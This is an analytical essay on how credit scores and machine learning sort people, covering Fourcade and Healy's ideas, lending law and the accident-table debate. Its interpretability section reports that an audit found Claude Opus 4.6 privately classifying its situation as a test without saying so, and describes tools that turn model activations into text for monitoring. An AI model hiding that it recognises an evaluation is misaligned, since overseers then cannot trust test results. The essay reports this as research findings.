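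Farrell and Fourcade see a more important difference in how people can respond. People who know their official category can accept it, fight it or organise around it, and officials may then revise it. Machine learning often assigns people to groups without their knowledge and adjusts to how they react. In American lending, redlining was open discrimination that anyone could see on a map. Credit scores replaced it with an individual number that was harder to fight collectively. Some lenders' models now use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. A borrower is unlikely to think of objecting to that or of finding others in the same position.

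The Google case doesn't fit this contrast well. Alciné could protest because the app showed its label, which was an ordinary English word. Google's staff then removed the label by hand. Official categories can also be secret, as police watch lists often are. People's ability to object therefore seems to depend more on whether the organisation shows them the result in terms they understand than on whether an official or a machine drew the boundary. Groups that a machine has learned are harder to object to because many have no ordinary name.

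### What researchers can now read

Fourcade and Healy write that the reasons behind the rules in the most advanced models are "impenetrable for the human mind". People who have the model can still see its numbers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that researchers know exactly what happens inside a network mathematically, but not what it means.

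Researchers long hoped to close this gap by fully reverse-engineering networks, but two leading teams now give that aim less priority. Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

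In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one way to translate the numbers inside a language model into words. They train a copy of the model to describe a set of these numbers, and a second copy has to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried.

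The descriptions included users' traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model classified its situation as a test but didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

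A different tool reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The new version still has to filter out spurious words, and they present the result as preliminary.

"Impenetrable" is therefore too strong a word in 2026. Researchers can read some of the categories into which a model puts people, which is close to what Fourcade and Healy thought impossible. The word is still fair if it means that nobody can follow every step from input to output. Knowing that a model represents a category also doesn't show why it made a decision. A lending model might encode an applicant's gender without using it. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity that encodes gender and see whether the decision changes. The recent work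 also concerns language models, so it doesn't show that a bank could explain a neural network trained on credit files.

### What a lender has to explain

Fourcade and Healy write that the law requires scoring tools to be "interpretable or comprehensible to scorer and scored alike". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly calls the opacity of AI models a legal barrier to using them for mortgages. Both statements go somewhat further than the law does. American and European rules mainly require an explanation of the decision, not a model that people can understand from end to end.

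In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to name the main factors that counted against the applicant. Saying that the applicant fell short of the minimum score isn't enough. But under the regulation's official commentary, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without further detail.

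With a scorecard that adds up points, a lender can find the main reasons for a refusal by checking where the applicant lost the most points. This is harder with a neural network because its inputs interact. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both high credit utilisation and a short credit history. Fixing either problem would get the applicant the loan, so it is unclear which is the main reason. Different methods for dividing responsibility between the inputs can give different answers. A lender can legally use a complex model if it gives accurate reasons, but it is hard to know whether they are accurate.

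European law comes closer to the essay's claim. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, that producing a score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A credit bureau can therefore be subject to the rules even when a bank makes the final choice.

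An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used the data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

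The court added that it might be enough to tell customers how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work that out by rerunning the model with, say, a smaller debt, even if it doesn't understand how the model works. The customer may then learn how to pass next time without learning why debt counts as much as it does.

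## Whether a score is a classification, and what the later book added

In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy turned their work on scoring into a general account of digital capitalism. They argue that organisations can now record and score so much of what people do that measurement has become the normal way of allocating opportunities. The book covers the history of the web, finance and politics as well as scoring. Its third chapter, "Classification Situations", is the closest to the 2017 essay.

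### What returns in the book

The book defines a classification situation in almost the same way as the essay, but changes where the categories come from. In the essay, opaque machine learning was only beginning to spread across markets. Bonnamy (2025) explains in a review, *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*, that in the book opaque models routinely generate the situations people find themselves in. Fourcade and Healy call the new categories "post-demographic", because they group people by what they are likely to do or like instead of by age, sex or race.

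The later book describes the duality of scores and classifications as a "fusion" of naming and ranking. In the 2017 essay the two alternate over time, but the book adds that a single system can do both at once. The clearest example is TrueSkill, Microsoft's method for rating Xbox players, which Viljoen discusses in *Every Relevant Detail*, a law review essay on the book. TrueSkill updates players' ratings after every game and puts the best players on a public leaderboard. The ratings also sort players into tiers, which help decide who plays whom. The results of those games change the ratings again, and the cycle can repeat several times in an evening.

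A game is an easy case, because its designers decide what counts as winning. Fourcade and Healy argue that the same methods are spreading to parts of life where nobody has decided what counts as winning, such as dating. Viljoen finds the argument largely persuasive but thinks they apply it too broadly. For example, the book's chapter on finance discusses meme stocks, which seem to have more to do with hype than with ranking.

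### Eigencapital

The chapter's main new concept is "eigencapital", the combined digital record that sums up a person's position across many scoring systems and works as a resource. Fourcade and Healy adapt it from Pierre Bourdieu's idea of cultural capital, meaning the education, tastes and manners that help some people get on in life. Someone with plenty of eigencapital gets through credit checks, border controls and hiring software easily. People with very low scores form what Fourcade and Healy jokingly call a "lumpenscoretariat", after Marx's lumpenproletariat. They hinted at eigencapital in the 2017 essay, where they suggested that classification situations might "cohere" across markets as firms came to share data and methods.

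The name comes from eigenvectors, which statisticians use to find the weighted combination of several measures that captures most of the variation between people. How much one combination can capture depends on how closely the measures agree. If k scores have the same spread, and each pair has the same positive correlation r, the best combination captures this share of the total variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

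With ten scores and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 73%, so a single number would carry most of the information in all ten. With a correlation of 0.1, the share is only 19%, not much more than the 10% that any one score accounts for by itself.

The sociologist Nitsan Chorev doubts that anyone wants such a number. Chorev (2025) points out in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society* that a credit card company and a university administrator need to know different things about people and would presumably prefer different metrics. Chorev sees little evidence outside China of a move towards a single ranking. Fourcade and Healy reply that they never predicted one. Even China has several social credit systems, and the United States has several competing credit scores. They say that a credit score represents eigencapital about as poorly as a diploma represents cultural capital. They had already conceded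 in the book that the information is "not all gathered into a single place".

This answers the objection to a single ranking, but it leaves open whether all these scores add up to one resource. Even if nobody calculates a total, people who score well with lenders have an advantage almost everywhere if they also score well with insurers, landlords and employers. Neither side in the symposium gives figures on how strongly these scores correlate. There is some reason to expect high correlations around credit, since American insurers and landlords use scores built from the same credit files, but much less reason to expect a dating app's scores to correlate with them.

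Chorev also thinks that adding scores together misses Bourdieu's interest in how people convert one kind of capital into another. Rich parents can buy a place at an elite school, and an influencer can turn an online following into money. Fourcade and Healy accept the point and add that follower counts are already numbers, which should make them easier to price than good taste.

Viljoen raises a different limit, which is that a company can make a lot of money from personal data without ranking anybody. Tesla can use data from its cars to set a driver's insurance premium, which depends on how that driver compares with others. But it can also use the same data to train self-driving software, and the driver's rank is irrelevant to that.

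### Do scores displace older categories?

In the same symposium, the sociologist Greta Krippner suggests that naming and ranking may create "friction" with each other rather than fuse. Krippner's example is insurance. Some car insurers offer devices that record how customers brake and take corners, and advertise a personal price. Yet insurers still set most prices by categories such as age, gender and marital status.

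Fourcade and Healy reply that they don't think rankings have replaced older categories. They claim that organisations increasingly use scores to decide which category a person belongs in. Schools have long done this by using an IQ threshold to label children "gifted", but software now also predicts people's sex or ethnicity from their behaviour. They say that insurers have had less reason to change because the law lets them keep their traditional groups, but that the industry is catching up fast. This explanation is reasonable, but in giving it they concede that law and habit can keep scores out of a market where scoring is technically possible.

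Krippner had already compared insurance with credit in a 2022 article with Daniel Hirschman. That article led to a longer argument by Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, published in December 2025 as *Comment and Reply*. None of the contributors cites "Categories All the Way Down", but they are arguing about its central claim.

Krippner and Hirschman distinguish class-based from attribute-based systems. A class-based system prices a person as a member of a group. One American car insurance table, reproduced in a 1979 government report, had 161 classes. One class was unmarried women of 20 who had taken driver training and drove for pleasure or on a farm. Everyone in a class got the same multiplier on their premium. An attribute-based system, such as an early credit scorecard, adds up points for a person's separate characteristics, so two applicants can reach the same total with nothing else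 in common.

Krippner and Hirschman argue that this makes scores harder to fight. In the 1980s the National Organization for Women sued Pennsylvania's car insurers for discriminating against low-mileage drivers, who tended to be women. It lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by gender. In credit, the campaign against sex discrimination faded soon after lenders adopted scoring in the mid-1970s. But Congress had just outlawed such discrimination, which could also explain why the campaign faded. Krippner and Hirschman reply that scoring let discrimination continue in a form that was harder to see. They may be right, but comparing two markets can't easily separate the effect of the scores from that of the law.

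### Brubaker's objection

Brubaker accepts most of this but thinks it is a mistake to call scoring a kind of classification. Classification needs classes, and a credit score only places people higher or lower on a scale. FICO labels its scores from "poor" to "exceptional", but the labels are meant to help consumers, and lenders choose their own cut-offs and may each use several. For loans that staff assess by hand, the American mortgage company Fannie Mae has six minimum scores between 620 and 720, depending on the type of loan, the property and the borrower's debts.

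Brubaker calls the resulting groups "nonce-classifications" because they serve only one purpose, whereas race, gender and nationality apply to people across different parts of life. Brubaker also argues that most machine-learning "classifiers" don't create a system of categories. A spam filter, for example, only recognises whether a message belongs to a category that people have already defined. On this view, what people get depends increasingly on what they do rather than who they are. Brubaker doesn't see this as good news, because a very accurate score could tie people's rewards to their past behaviour more tightly than any category did.

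This is a good objection to the idea that scores turn into categories, because a borrower with a score of 650 may be acceptable for one loan and not for another. The objection doesn't affect the other half of the essay's claim, that scores are made from categories. Fannie Mae's rules even support that half, because nobody can look up the right cut-off without first classifying the loan.

Brubaker also overstates the importance of the varying cut-offs. "Subprime" became a familiar name for a kind of borrower without lenders having to agree on exactly where it begins. Many ordinary categories, such as middle age, have vague boundaries.

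### The accident table

Fourcade and Healy defend a different sort of duality, in which groups and attributes are two ways of presenting the same information. They demonstrate this with a table of car accidents. The table covers 68,694 people involved in accidents in Maine, according to University of Chicago lecture notes that use the same data, *Loglinear Models for Contingency Tables*.

Fourcade and Healy divide these people into eight groups by gender, location and seat belt use. Each group's risk factor is the number of people injured divided by the number uninjured. For unbelted rural women it is 973 / 3,246 = 0.300, and for belted urban men it is 380 / 10,969 = 0.035. These figures are odds, so they are higher than the share of people injured, which is 23% for unbelted rural women.

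| Group | Injured | Uninjured | Risk factor | Simple points card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, urban, no belt | 996 | 7,287 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| Women, urban, belt | 759 | 11,587 | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| Women, rural, no belt | 973 | 3,246 | 0.300 | 0.296 |
| Women, rural, belt | 757 | 6,134 | 0.123 | 0.131 |
| Men, urban, no belt | 812 | 10,381 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Men, urban, belt | 380 | 10,969 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
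| Men, rural, no belt | 1,084 | 6,123 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| Men, rural, belt | 513 | 6,693 | 0.077 | 0.076 |

An analyst can turn the table into personal scores by giving each person the risk factor of their group. Fourcade and Healy do something similar for ten people picked at random, after adding age to the model and multiplying by 100. A 41-year-old unbelted rural woman scores 29, and a 71-year-old belted urban man scores 3. A reader who saw only this list would take it for an attribute-based system.

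The match between the two is exact only if the score includes every interaction, meaning every way in which the effect of one attribute depends on another. Eight groups need eight numbers: a starting value, one number for each of the three attributes, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three together. A simple points card has only the first four. With the figures from the University of Chicago notes, it looks like this:

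odds = 0.0357 × 1.72 (if a woman) × 2.13 (if rural) × 2.26 (if unbelted)

The starting value of 0.0357 makes the predicted total of injuries match the real one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the familiar points. The last column of the table shows that the card does well, with its worst errors, about 6%, for women wearing belts. If the simple card were correct, chance would produce a fit at least this poor about 11% of the time, so these data give no strong reason to reject it.

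A scorecard that gives points for each trait separately can get some groups wrong. Suppose the odds are 0.2 for young men, and 0.1 for young women, older men and older women. A card that is right about the last three groups gives no points for being young and none for being a man, so it puts young men at 0.1 too. Adding an entry for young men fixes the error by putting a group into the score.

The difference also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, while a simple card needs 11 numbers. Thirty produce more than a billion groups, most of them empty, while the card needs only 31 numbers. A lender can therefore score someone whose combination of attributes it has never seen before, but an insurer that prices each group on its own accident record would have no record from which to set that person's price.

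No one can recover the group from the score alone, either. Unbelted urban men and belted rural men have almost the same risk factor, and both have a score of 8 in the list of personal scores. Fourcade and Healy write that "if you have one, you can get to the other", but this is true only for someone who still has the attribute data. Krippner and Hirschman's argument is about the people who get the number, and these people usually don't know how others reached it.

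Fourcade and Healy show that unlike people can share a price without being scored. In the 1979 insurance table, a married man of 19 with driver training had the same multiplier as an unmarried woman of 18 without it. They also correct the idea that a credit score is unique to its owner. Scores from 300 to 850 allow only 551 whole numbers, so 200 million people would average more than 360,000 per score.

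### What insurers do with the mathematics

Krippner and Hirschman say the demonstration is "irrefutable" as logic but leaves out how people experience insurance classification and credit scoring. A cell in the insurance table holds people, and the insurer sets one price for all of them, while a cell in a credit scorecard holds a characteristic, and the lender decides only after adding up the points. Insurance classes also use categories that people already recognise, such as gender and age, but the group of people with a given credit score exists only because of the scoring.

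In 2022 they wrote that people with the same credit score share an outcome but no social experience. They now accept that being refused credit is itself a social experience, and that "subprime borrowers" could become a group capable of political action. They still think this is less likely than action by a group that existed before the score.

Their best evidence is that insurers have long been able to price by attribute but mostly haven't. According to the historian Dan Bouk, American insurers could price individual risk factors at the turn of the twentieth century but made little use of the technique, which clashed with professional norms and with rules built around risk classes. According to recent research on driving data, insurers that use machine learning also tend to assign customers to a conventional class first and then adjust the price a little for behaviour. It would be hard to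 explain why insurers have kept using classes for so long if classes and attributes were interchangeable in practice.

Krippner and Hirschman admit that insurance may be a special case, and that marketing and political polling have changed more. Car insurers still price by group, but they often use credit-based scores to define some of those groups, much as the 2017 essay would lead one to expect.

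Fourcade and Healy think the kind of data matters more than its form. Modern scores are presented as records of what people do, almost as they do it, so a bad score looks like the person's own fault. Fourcade and Healy also give examples of people fighting over attributes. Many Americans object to insurers using credit history but are more willing to accept data on how they drive. Facebook put people into "ethnic affinity" groups based on behaviour such as the music they liked, and let advertisers select these groups for housing adverts. After press coverage in 2016 and legal action by civil rights groups, Facebook agreed in 2019 to remove the option for housing and other sensitive adverts. Unlike Facebook's categories, however, most combinations of attributes don't have names that anyone could understand.

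The two sides agree more about politics than their argument about tables suggests. In *Tales of light and darkness*, a 2025 reply to other reviewers, Fourcade and Healy say that collective action becomes harder as people concentrate on improving their own position. Krippner and Hirschman agree that fast-moving behavioural data discourages protest, but think the form of the system contributes too.

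### Two versions of duality

The 2025 claim that groups and attributes are the same thing seen from two sides holds for a small table that includes every interaction, and it is often a good approximation for a simple scorecard. But it is a poor guide to what companies will do or how their customers will respond, as the history of insurance shows.

The 2017 claim holds up better because it was about a process, in which people divide scores into categories and build new scores from them. Nobody in the exchange disputes that scores start from categories. But Brubaker's objection does show that drawing a line on a scale isn't enough to create a lasting category. A band is more likely to become one when many organisations use the same label, as they did with "subprime" borrowers and AAA bonds. A lender's private cut-off for one type of loan is very unlikely to become one. Insurance tiers fall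 somewhere in between. Few drivers would think of themselves as "non-standard", but those in that tier still pay more.
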